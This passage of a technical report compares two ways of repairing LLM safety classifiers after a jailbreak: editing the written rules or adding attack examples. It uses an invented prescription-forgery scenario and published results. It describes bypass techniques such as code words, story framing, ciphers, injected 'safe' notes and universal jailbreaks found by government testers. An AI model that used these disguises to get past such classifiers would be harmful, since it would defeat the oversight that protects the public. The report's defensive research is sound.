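In the first test, the prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score only 46.3%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing models. The safeguard models did much better than the general-purpose gpt-oss models they were built from, which suggests the extra training helped. On the two public datasets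 the differences were smaller, and gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than both safeguard models on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot.

According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and the model is slow and expensive to run on all traffic. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company first runs small, fast classifiers to find the relevant texts and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. It sometimes runs the reasoning in the background so that users do not have to wait, and steps in later if the verdict is "unsafe".

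A rule edit can't repair a bypass that the first stage doesn't pass on to the second. If the health service used such a system, its small classifier might classify bypass B as a chat about greeting cards and not pass it on. The service would then have to retrain the small classifier or send more traffic to the second stage.

### Learning to follow unfamiliar rules

Adding a policy to the prompt of an ordinary safeguard classifier may achieve little. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DynaGuard* with rules that companies might set for their chatbots, such as a ban on giving discounts. To build the training data, they wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined them into 40,000 policies paired with simulated conversations. The test set has 543 conversations and uses none of the training rules. Some of these conversations include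 attempts to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule.

Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, had an F1 score of only 13.1 on this test, even though the team had entered the policy as a custom category. GuardReasoner, a classifier that reasons before giving its verdict, scored 22.0. The team's DynaGuard, with 8 billion parameters, scored 73.1, ahead of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o-mini at 70.1. On six ordinary safety benchmarks, GuardReasoner averaged slightly higher than DynaGuard, 81.5 against 81.1. A good score on familiar kinds of harm therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a classifier will follow a new rule.

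The training data seems to explain much of the difference. Hoover and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on different data:

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard (ordinary safety) | F1 on unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Ordinary safety examples | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |

Training on safety examples nearly doubled the score on ordinary safety but barely helped with new policies. Training on varied policies helped with both, though it helped less with ordinary safety than the safety examples did.

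A policy-reading classifier that skips written reasoning is faster and may be good enough for many uses. DynaGuard still scored 72.5 on unfamiliar policies without it. But most of the rules in this test concern business conduct, and the result may not hold for attackers who work hard to disguise a dangerous request.

### Long policies and changed wording

A classifier can become less accurate as the policy in its prompt grows. OpenAI found in early testing that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although it can give reasonable results with about 10,000. Each additional policy in the prompt lowers accuracy slightly but meaningfully. In the DynaGuard tests, the general-purpose Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40.

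The chemical-weapons specification that Sharma and colleagues published has more than 100 allowed categories and would probably exceed the recommended length. Length matters less for a trained classifier, because the categories shape the training data and take up no room in the prompt.

The developer could check one rule at a time. Hoover and colleagues labeled their training conversations this way, because general-purpose models judge single rules most reliably. In deployment, however, a policy with *k* rules would need *k* checks for each text. If each check wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless texts and the errors are independent, the share blocked by at least one is

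1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

For *f* = 0.1% and *k* = 40, this is 3.9%.

A changed sentence can also affect verdicts under other rules, because the model reads the whole policy each time. After the service adds its rule on altered prescriptions, the model might start to read "imitating a doctor's signature" more broadly and block a question about electronic signatures. The evidence is indirect. OpenAI found that extra policies lower accuracy, which shows that text about one subject can affect verdicts on another, but the finding does not measure the effect of rewording a single rule.

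The service can compare the old and new rules on a sample of texts, this time with the classifier itself. Some verdicts will differ by chance if the model samples its reasoning, as Hoover and colleagues' model did. They repeated their tests with up to six random seeds to reduce this variation. The service should also compare two runs of the old rules. If 12 verdicts in 10,000 differ between those runs and 15 differ between the old and new rules, the edit probably changed little.

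Training can also address the problem. *AdaGuard* describes a classifier trained on pairs of cases that differ in either the policy or the behavior, so that it learns which violations should change as a result. The classifier lists every rule that a text breaks, which would make an unintended change easier to trace.

Another weakness is that the attacker's text enters the same prompt as the policy and can contain instructions of its own. Notes claiming that a message was safe had already got past Llama Guard 2. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models say "access granted" against their instructions. The larger safeguard model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the models they were based on. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, so they do not directly measure how often an attacker could change a verdict. They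 are still a reason to test any policy-reading classifier against such instructions.

### Attack examples in the prompt

Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers for chemical weapons with three that they had only prompted. The first prompt gave instructions without examples (zero-shot), the second also asked for reasoning before the verdict, and the third included 32 labeled examples from the training data. All three prompted classifiers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the trained ones used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The trained classifiers still stopped the most attacks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least to run.

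The team then gave the prompted classifier more examples, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts that it had misjudged without examples. More examples generally helped, but each one lengthened the prompt, and the prompted classifier never matched the smaller trained classifier. It also could not easily score an answer word by word as the guarded model wrote it.

The compute comparison favored long prompts because it assumed that the system had already processed and stored the fixed part of the prompt. Under that assumption, using 32 examples took no more computation than using none. Storing the prompt could not remove the computation added by reasoning. For an average exchange, the input and output classifiers together wrote 483 tokens of reasoning, about 80% of the length of the guarded model's answer.

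These results are weaker evidence about rule edits. The zero-shot input classifier's template had two short criteria, one on chemical weapons and one on codes, instead of the full lists of prohibited and allowed categories. The classifier might have done better with those lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also dates from 2024, and newer models may follow instructions better.

### Searching a library of known cases

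A developer with thousands of known attacks cannot put them all in every prompt, but can store them in a library and retrieve the few that most resemble the text being classified. Peng and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard 2. They used an embedding model to find the five attacks or generated variants most similar to each request, then gave these to the classifier as examples for judging it.

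Fine-tuning the same classifier blocked more attacks, both original and modified, and increased refusals less. One possible reason is that Llama Guard 2 had not been trained to use retrieved examples. The five retrieved examples were all attacks, even when the request was harmless, so the classifier had no harmless example to compare it with. Long attacks were also difficult because Llama Guard 2 can read only 8,192 tokens, so the team had to cut the middle out of longer prompts.

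The team also tried a repair that leaves the classifier unchanged. For each known attack, a language model wrote a short reminder of the guarded model's principles. The system then matched each user request to the most similar known attack and added that attack's reminder to the request. This worked better than fine-tuning when only copies of the observed attacks were available. Adding generated variants helped it little, and fine-tuning then did better.

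*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that also retrieves harmless examples. For each text, it finds the two nearest harmful and the two nearest harmless examples, along with a short explanation of each label. A version of Llama 3 trained to use such examples then reads them with the text. The score is the probability the model gives to the word "unsafe", so the developer can still set a threshold.

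The team trained the system on one collection of prompts for image generators and tested it on another. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every harmful text scores above every harmless one. Without any retraining, the result rose from 0.229 with the original library to 0.791 after they added 1,691 examples from the new collection and one other. Averaged over plain and disguised prompts, it rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with 212 added examples and to 0.677 with all 1,691, so the early additions helped most. The added examples and the test prompts came from the same collections, so this is closer to catching variants of a known attack than to catching a new one.

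Chen and colleagues also swapped all the labels in the library to see whether the classifier would follow them. Over 99% of the harmless texts it had passed became "unsafe", but only 12% of the harmful ones became "safe". They attribute this difference to Llama 3's safety training. A library may therefore work well for adding blocks but poorly for removing them. If the health service decided to allow prescriptions written by nurses, new harmless examples might not stop the false positives. But a failed variant stored as "harmful" could immediately cause the classifier to block similar harmless requests.

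Retrieval also depends on finding the right example. When Chen and colleagues inserted punctuation into the words of the test prompts, the result with the full library fell from 0.791 to 0.318. The search may have returned less relevant examples, or the classifier may have failed to recognize the altered words.

Changing the code word in bypass B could cause a similar failure. Suppose the library contains the "greeting card" conversation and the next attacker calls the prescription a "cake recipe". An embedding search may instead return harmless chats about baking and attacks that use other tricks. Storing variants with many code words makes a useful match more likely. The service could also include one coded conversation in every prompt, so that it doesn't depend on the search, but only a few attacks can be included this way.

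## How far each repair generalizes

Attackers rarely resend a blocked attack word for word, so a repair that stops only the attack that prompted it is of little use. The next attack may have new content, a new form or both. Content or form is known if the repaired classifier trained on examples of it, and new otherwise. Pairing known or new content with known or new form gives four kinds of test, and the two repairs should do well on different ones.

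### What to expect after bypasses A and B

Suppose the health service repairs two copies of its classifier. For copy A, it adds the rule against changing a genuine prescription and regenerates the data. For copy B, it leaves the rules unchanged and adds the coded conversation, with variants and matched harmless examples. The pipeline's transformations include neither code words nor short stories.

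| Test | Copy A, after the rule edit | Copy B, after adding attack examples |
|---|---|---|
| Known content, known form | Changing the strength on a prescription, in plain words: blocks it | Forging a prescription, with different code words: blocks it |
| Known content, new form | Changing the strength, in code: probably misses it | Forging a prescription, inside a short story: probably misses it |
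| New content, known form | Using one prescription at two pharmacies, in plain words: probably misses it | Changing the strength, in code: depends on what it learned |
| New content, new form | Using one prescription at two pharmacies, in code: misses it | Changing the strength, inside a short story: misses it |

The rule edit should cover many ways of changing a prescription, because the language model writes examples across the whole category. It should do little against disguises, which come from the transformations, or against requests about using one prescription at two pharmacies, which no rule mentions. The score for those pharmacy requests may still rise a bit because they resemble the new harmful examples.

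Adding the attack examples should help the classifier catch requests that use other code words. It will probably help less with a forgery request inside a short story, which shares only its content with the examples, because the classifier could already recognize that content in plain words.

The rules for copy B still allow a user to ask in code how to change the strength. If the classifier has learned to work out what the code words mean, it treats the request like bypass A and lets it through. If it has learned to block all code words, it blocks the request and misleadingly appears to generalize better. The service can distinguish these cases only by also testing harmless conversations in code.

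A rough model shows why some attacks need both repairs. Suppose the classifier blocks an attack only if it recognizes the content, with probability *c*, and sees through the form, with probability *f*. If these are independent,

P(block) = *c* × *f*

For the coded request to change the strength, suppose *c* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.4 before any repair, so the classifier blocks 8% of such attacks. If the rule edit raises *c* to 0.95, it blocks 38%. If the attack examples raise *f* to 0.95 instead, it blocks 19%. With both repairs, it blocks 90%. The model does not hold for a classifier that takes the shortcut of blocking the form without recognizing the content.

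### Published tests of known content

Peng and colleagues tested their repaired classifier on new requests, but these came from the same public collection as the training requests and concerned similar harms, such as bomb-making and hacking. Their tests with the original strategies therefore used known content in a known form, and the classifier blocked nearly all of those attacks. The modified strategies were only partly new in form, because each kept the original idea and changed one part, such as the cipher. The classifier blocked most of these attacks too, so attack examples can protect against closely related forms.

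Protection is less likely to extend to unrelated forms of attack. Before Sangfor repaired its classifier for mathematical notation, the classifier's F1 score on the notation was only 68.7, even though it had already learned classical Chinese and role-play. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise describes training on generated attacks as brittle when the examples cover too few strategies.

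Classifiers that nobody has repaired also do worse on prompts in new forms. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Llama Guard on 100 harmful prompts in ordinary language, and it blocked 72% of them. When they rewrote each prompt in three forms that the classifier had not trained on, it blocked a much smaller share.

Sharma and colleagues ran the largest test of new forms of attack. All their attacks sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, which the written specification clearly prohibits. The team built the attacks by combining techniques from published jailbreaks, their own earlier testing, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. The 5,681 held-out attempts used techniques absent from the training transformations, including some that were entirely new and some designed to get past classifiers.

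The system with classifiers blocked over 95% of held-out attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers therefore stopped more than 94% of the attacks the model would otherwise have answered. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

This is good evidence that training data generated from rules can protect against forms of attack it does not contain. The team also used transformations based on known jailbreaking techniques, so the written rules were not solely responsible for the result. Because the test measured a whole classifier, it provides little evidence about what one rule edit would add.

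The team's output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on attacks with familiar techniques, and the team gives two reasons why the held-out attacks may have been easier to catch. First, the classifier reads only the answers, and a new way of asking does not necessarily produce a new kind of answer. Second, the held-out attacks more often made the guarded model give poor answers, which the team suspects the classifier was more likely to flag. Cunningham and colleagues later found that attacks vary widely in how much they weaken the model, so the next attack may produce fewer of these poor answers.

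The thresholds may also have helped, because the team chose them to catch as many attacks in its own collection as possible. If that collection included the held-out attempts, the result is too favorable, though probably only slightly, because tuning two thresholds allows little overfitting.

### Published tests of new content

There is less evidence on whether a repair generalizes to new content. Before Sangfor repaired its classifier for gambling, the classifier had already learned two new categories of misinformation, but it scored only 60.0 on gambling. This is unsurprising, because Ming and colleagues deliberately keep each repair within its category. The examples generated for gambling, for instance, vary the game but stay on gambling.

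Hoover and colleagues' experiment with policies in the prompt gave a similar result, since training on ordinary safety examples barely helped with unfamiliar policies.

Neither Peng and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues tested new content in a new form. Both repairs should be weakest against that combination, which an attacker who finds a gap in the rules can easily produce by adding a disguise.

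### Why the two main results cannot be compared

Sharma and colleagues report the share of attacks blocked, while Peng and colleagues report how far the attack success rate fell. Converted to the same measure, the fall from 86% to under 5% in the chemical-weapons test is a cut of more than 94%. Peng and colleagues' cut on modified strategies was 93.6%. The two numbers look like a tie between the repairs, but almost everything about the tests was different:

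| | Test of attack examples | Test of data generated from rules |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Llama Guard 2, reading requests | Two classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for requests and one for answers |
| Harm | Many kinds, including hacking and identity theft | Chemical weapons |
| Attacks | Known strategies and modified versions of them | Techniques absent from the training transformations |
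| Grading | A version of Llama 3 judges whether the attack worked | A language model compares the answer with a list of expected topics |
| Threshold | Same refusal rate as before the repair | Most attacks caught within fixed limits on refusals |

The choice of attacks alone can change the measured attack success rate several-fold. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a test of one guard model against two automated attack methods, with 300 attempts each. One method succeeded in 3% of attempts and the other in 19%. The more successful method made a median of 24 tries per request, compared with 720 for the other, so a larger budget does not explain the difference. Only three attempts succeeded with both methods.

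### A fair comparison

A literature search in October 2026 found no study that tried both repairs on the same classifier after the same bypass. Ming and colleagues come close, since they distinguish new forms from new content, but they try only the repair that suits each kind of bypass.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment on a different kind of defense, which adjusts a few components inside the guarded model. The training settings stayed the same and only the harmful examples changed:

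| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests answered | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Plain requests and two kinds of attack | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |
| Attacks written by people only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| Attacks optimized by computer only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |

Examples of plain requests alone gave almost the same protection as a mix of plain requests and attacks. One possible reason is that a model has to understand a disguised request to answer it, so the information needed to recognize the harm is already inside the model. A small separate classifier may not understand the disguise at all. The result therefore justifies testing whether attack examples are needed, but not leaving them out of a separate classifier.

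A direct comparison would start from one trained classifier and one bypass. The developer would train four versions, each with 4,000 additional examples, half of them harmless:

- a control, with more examples from the old rules
- the rule edit, with examples from the changed categories
- the attack examples, with variants and matched harmless texts
- both repairs, with 2,000 examples from each

The control is necessary because retraining on more data can by itself improve a classifier. The same language model should write all the examples, and the same filters should check them. Otherwise the developer may mistake a difference in how the examples were produced for a difference between the repairs.

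Bypass A favors the rule edit and bypass B favors the attack examples, so the developer should repeat the experiment with several bypasses of each kind. For bypasses like A, the old data contains harmless examples that conflict with the new attack examples. Removing those harmless examples from all four versions keeps the conflict from determining the result. The developer could measure the effect of the conflict in a separate test that leaves them in.

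Next, the developer sets every version to the same false-positive rate on harmless text kept out of training. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 texts produce about 10 false positives. That count is consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the true rates of two versions with the same count could differ by a factor of three. With 100,000 texts and 100 false positives, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

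The attacks should be split in three ways:

- **By form.** The developer keeps a whole family of disguises out of training, tests on it, and repeats this for each family.
- **By topic.** The developer keeps one kind of content out of the examples. For instance, the new rule could mention refills while no training example does, which would show whether the classifier learned more than the cases it saw.
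- **By attacker.** All attempts by one person go either into training or into the test.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses the split by form to test a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Each round leaves one of four attack families out of training and validation, and the harmless prompts are divided into separate sets. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false positives. All four families have the same goal, however, so the test covers new forms but no new content. Each round also had only about 1,000 harmless test prompts, and zero errors on that many is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.3%.

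Cunningham and colleagues split their test of about 7,000 exchanges by attacker. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against their best linear probe when they set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, which they acknowledge may make the success rate look too low. A fair comparison should grade the text the user received before the block.

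Each test also needs harmless texts with the same topic or form as the attacks. Without them, a version of the classifier that blocks every short story would score best on the split by form.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

Good defenses let through few attacks, so the counts are small and chance has a large effect. Suppose 10 of 200 attempts succeed against one repaired classifier and 4 of 200 against the other. The success rates are 5% and 2%, and the rate for both groups together is *p* = 14/400 = 0.035. The usual test statistic is

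*z* = (0.05 − 0.02) / √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.6

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if *z* is at least 1.96. Here, two equally good classifiers would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. If the true rates were 5% and 2%, the developer would need almost 600 attempts per classifier for an 80% chance of a significant result.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) illustrates how uncertain attack success rates are when measured with roughly 100 attempts. In one model, training reduced the measured rate from 12.2% to 4.5%, but the 95% confidence intervals (7.1–20.1% and 1.8–10.8%) overlap. In other cases no attack succeeded, and the interval still reached 3.8%.

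Giving both classifiers the same saved exchanges makes better use of a small sample, because the developer can then look only at the attacks on which they disagree. In the example with 10 and 4 successes, suppose that all 4 attacks that beat the better classifier also beat the other one. Then they disagree on 6 attacks, all in the same direction. If the classifiers were equally good, this would happen with probability

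2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%

which is significant. If the two groups of successful attacks have nothing in common, the result stays inconclusive.

All of these calculations assume independent attempts. A language model can write 200 variants of one attack in minutes, but they may all succeed or fail for the same reason. If a test has *m* attempts per group and a correlation of *ρ* within each group, the effective number of attempts is

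*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Sharma and colleagues' 5,681 attempts cover only ten questions, about 568 each. If results on the same question had a correlation of just 0.01, the attempts would give about as much information as 850 independent ones. The difference between 95% and 14% is far too large for this to matter, but the smaller effective sample could easily reverse a comparison between two repairs that differ by a few percentage points. The developer should therefore test many different attacks instead of many variants of a few.

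### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the repair, many of which exploit the weaknesses the repair was meant to remove. A real attacker responds to a rule edit by looking for another act the rules do not mention, and to added attack examples by looking for another disguise. The fixed set contains few of these new attacks, so testing on it overstates how well both repairs work.

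Another problem with public test sets is that their prompts may have entered a classifier's training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the best classifier tested scored 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts but 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. The new prompts may have been harder, although another classifier scored only 6.5 points lower on them than on the public ones.

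An attacker also needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has probability *q* of bypassing the classifier, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99% for *q* = 5% and 87% for *q* = 2%. The second classifier lets through fewer than half as many attacks on a fixed test set, but a patient attacker has nearly the same chance of bypassing it. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than these figures.

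Adaptive tests confirm the gap between reported and actual protection. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses tested, which had reported attack success rates near zero. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) also found that fixed tests greatly overstated protection.

A fair comparison therefore needs a second round in which people devise new attacks on each repaired version, with equal time and without knowing which repair they face. Paid participants may still miss attacks that more determined people find. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests of a two-stage system, no participant in the bounty program found a single attack that got answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks after substantial effort.

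Human testing also produces few successes. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the team's final system in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. If they found one vulnerability after one repair and three after another, the difference would be too small to show which repair was better. The developer would learn more by also counting partial successes, such as the number of prohibited questions each participant got answered.

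## How long each repair takes and in what order to use them

A repair doesn't stop any attacks until the new classifier is running. A rule edit may allow more misuse overall than a set of attack examples, even if it blocks more attacks once deployed, because the old classifier keeps letting the bypass through while the developer prepares the edit.

### From the report to the release

After someone reports a bypass, the health service goes through these steps:

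| Step | Needed for |
|---|---|
| Replay the attack to confirm that it works | Both repairs |
| Find out why it got through | Both repairs |
| Generate variants and matched harmless examples, and discard the failures | Attack examples |
| Write the new rule and its allowed neighbor | Rule edit |
| Regenerate, filter and transform the synthetic data | Rule edit |
| Review the requests whose labels changed | Rule edit |
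| Train the classifier | Both repairs |
| Reset the threshold | Both repairs |
| Check that old attacks still fail and harmless requests still get through | Both repairs |
| Release the new version and test it in place | Both repairs |

A rule edit takes extra time because the service has to regenerate the data and review the side effects. Regeneration is mostly computing time, so the service can shorten it by using more machines. People have to do the review, and it is also necessary for a classifier that reads its rules with each request. If 600 labels change in a sample of 20,000 requests and each takes a minute to review, one person needs ten hours. If some of the changes are mistakes, the service rewords the rule and repeats both steps.

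Testing the released version is easy to skip. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented UK AISI from verifying how well the final setup worked.

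### Repair times that developers have reported

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the company's protections against its models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from Sharma and colleagues' tests with human attackers and split them by date into two halves. It generated variants of the earlier attacks, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took 1–2 hours, but Anthropic says deploying one can take days.

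The test probably makes the repair look a little more effective than it is, because some participants may have used the same technique in both halves. The repair also raised the false-positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks more harmless examples on advanced biology would fix this, but generating and checking them would add to the repair time.

In the same document, Anthropic expects that it can often adjust its classifiers within 1–10 days, but that attacks revealing a fundamental weakness will take weeks to months to fix. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an aim to reinforce the classifiers "within days to weeks". These are plans for future repairs, and neither document lists actual repairs with their dates.

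OpenAI reports that it fixed a security problem in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, within one business day. US CAISI had found two flaws in the agent and combined them with hidden instructions to take control of it. However, the flaws were ordinary software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI does not mention retraining a classifier. OpenAI also worked with UK AISI on biological misuse from May to August 2025, meeting about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily contact with its government testers in critical phases. Frequent contact helps a developer learn of bypasses sooner, but it does not show how long the repairs took.

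Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives dates for one repair. Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the jailbreak prompted export controls. Anthropic suspended access on June 12 and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier. Those 19 days include discussions with the government and outside tests, so the retraining may have taken much less time. Anthropic does not say whether it changed the rules, added attack examples or did both. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

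Four private organizations began testing the safeguards of GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) states that the company dealt with all their findings before launch. Each repair therefore took at most about five weeks, but OpenAI gives no times for individual repairs. Sangfor made 14 successful repairs in two months, or about one every four days, but a single repair may have taken longer if the company worked on several at once.

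Neither these accounts nor Sharma and colleagues report how long a rule edit took. A developer choosing between the repairs has to guess until it times the regeneration and review on its own system.

### Counting the misuse that each plan allows

In this invented example, attackers use a bypass successfully 100 times a day. A classifier retrained on attack examples can be released at the end of day 2 and would leave 20% of the misuse. Editing the rules would take until the end of day 10 and leave 5%.

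If *N* is the number of successful misuses a day, *d* the day on which a repair arrives and *r* the share of misuse that it leaves, the total over *T* days is

*E* = *N* [*d* + *r*(*T* − *d*)]

Over 30 days, the three possible plans give:

- patch alone: 2 × 100 + 28 × 20 = 760
- rule edit alone: 10 × 100 + 20 × 5 = 1,100
- patch, then rule edit: 2 × 100 + 8 × 20 + 20 × 5 = 460

The rule edit alone catches up with the patch alone when

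200 + 20(*T* − 2) = 1,000 + 5(*T* − 10)

which gives *T* ≈ 53 days. If the bypass would stop mattering sooner, for instance because the service is about to replace its chatbot, the patch is the better single repair. Using both is better still, because the patch covers the eight days before the edit arrives.

The calculation assumes that preparing the patch does not delay the edit. If the same staff do both, each day of delay adds 15 misuses, the difference between 20 and 5. Over a long period, skipping the patch would be better only if preparing it delayed the edit by more than about 43 days.

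The eight-day gap between the patch and the rule edit matters more. In Anthropic's test, training and evaluation took less than three hours, while deployment could take days. If deployment takes most of the time for both repairs, the rule edit may arrive soon after the patch. If the edit arrives on day 4, using it alone allows 530 misuses in 30 days and does better than the patch alone after about 15 days. Releasing the patch first then prevents only 160 misuses.

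The count also leaves out misuses from before the service learned of the bypass. If attackers had already used it for ten days, that would add 1,000 misuses to every plan's total, which is more than the difference of 640 between the best plan and the worst. In that case, the service would gain more from better monitoring than from a faster repair.

#### If attackers adapt

Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers typically develop new attacks against defenses that used to work, so the share of misuse that remains after a repair will probably grow. If attackers regain 4 percentage points a day, starting the day after a repair takes effect, misuse under the patch rises from 20 a day to 24, 28 and so on, up to the original 100.

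| Plan | No adaptation | Attackers adapt to the patch only | Attackers adapt to both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch alone | 760 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| Rule edit alone | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,860 |
| Patch, then rule edit | 460 | 572 | 1,332 |

If attackers adapt only to the patch, the rule edit alone overtakes it on day 19 instead of after 53 days. This could happen with a plainly worded attack that exploits a gap in the rules, because rewording it may defeat the patch but not a rule that covers the whole category. The last column is more realistic when attackers can also find another gap or add a disguise. Using both repairs allows the least misuse in all three cases.

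Experts can adapt quickly. In every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block these jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. The testers could see the exact policy wording and the classifier's verdicts as they worked, so ordinary attackers would probably need longer. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, where participants had less information, the four who answered all eight questions each needed an estimated 33 hours or more.

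Government testers have also built a system that automatically improves attacks. Anthropic reports that the system turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. If an attack still works occasionally after a patch, it may therefore give attackers a useful starting point.

### When a fast patch is enough

Peng and colleagues name three conditions under which rapid repairs can keep misuse under control. The developer has to notice new attacks before malicious users exploit them. It has to release updates quickly, which requires clear procedures and efficient testing and deployment. Finally, a single failure must not be able to cause great harm, because some attacks will succeed before the repair arrives.

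The first condition depends partly on who finds the attack. Anthropic pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, uses stronger classifiers to detect attacks after the fact, and hires companies to watch public forums and black markets. These measures work best if well-meaning testers find the same attacks as malicious users. Peng and colleagues add that attackers may try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before using it for something dangerous, which would give the developer some warning.

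The third condition depends on whether an attacker needs one answer or many. Anthropic assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build one of the weapons it is concerned about. If so, a jailbreak that works for two days would give only limited help. The company says it is unsure, because someone might get a useful plan in a short time and carry it out without the model.

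On this basis, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in 5–10, or less. If each one lasts *d* days and a new one appears every *g* days, without overlap, the share of days on which one is available is

*d* / *g*

If each repair takes two days, a new public jailbreak could appear every 10–20 days without exceeding this share, but if each takes ten days, one could appear only every 50–100 days. Anthropic's figure was a forecast made at launch, and it depends as much on how often people find such attacks as on how fast the company makes repairs.

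If a single success can be catastrophic, neither repair is fast enough. Suppose each misuse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The 200 misuses before the patch arrives already carry a risk of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The developer then has to act before either repair is ready. It can lower the threshold, block the whole topic or switch the model off. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are using to disrupt a power grid, Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

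### Choosing the order

A developer with several open bypasses first has to decide which one to work on. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

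The first two criteria concern the harm from each misuse, and the last two affect how soon and how often attackers will use the bypass. By Anthropic's account, the technique that led to the export controls would score low on the first criterion, because every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to have outsiders do the scoring.

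The cause of the bypass determines the order of repairs. If a gap in the rules caused it, as in bypass A, the service should release a patch first and the rule edit when it is ready. The patch contradicts the harmless examples that came from the old rules, so the service has to remove those examples before training. Removing them is quicker than regenerating all the data, but it may cause more false positives on ordinary questions about genuine prescriptions. The service should treat the patch as temporary and check it again once the new rule is in force.

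For bypass B, the service should add attack examples first, and it does not need to edit the rules on forgery. It can release the examples that are variants of the observed attack while it builds and tests the code-word transformation.

When the classifier lacks the information it needs, a patch can only be a temporary measure. A redesign, such as Anthropic's move to an exchange classifier, can take months. In the meantime, adding attack examples may reduce the misuse but increase false positives.

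A rare bypass may not justify a patch. Suppose attackers use it once a day and the patch would block 50 harmless users a day. In the eight days before the rule edit arrives, the patch would prevent about six misuses and block 400 harmless users. The service might reasonably wait for the edit if the bypass helps people forge prescriptions, but not if it helps them make nerve agents.

### Upkeep over many rounds

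After each repair, the service should keep the attack as a regression test to check that later versions of the classifier still block it. Each test should also include a few held-out variants of the attack and some harmless requests in the same form.

The service should save the guarded model's answer along with the request, so that it can test the classifier on the original exchange. If it only replays old prompts, an attack may fail because a newer model answers differently, even though the classifier would still miss the original exchange.

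Regression tests do not replace held-out tests. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks from UK AISI both to improve and to measure its monitors. In its later work on GPT-5.6, the company's best automated attack completed 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks before repairs and 0% afterward, but that same attack had guided the repairs.

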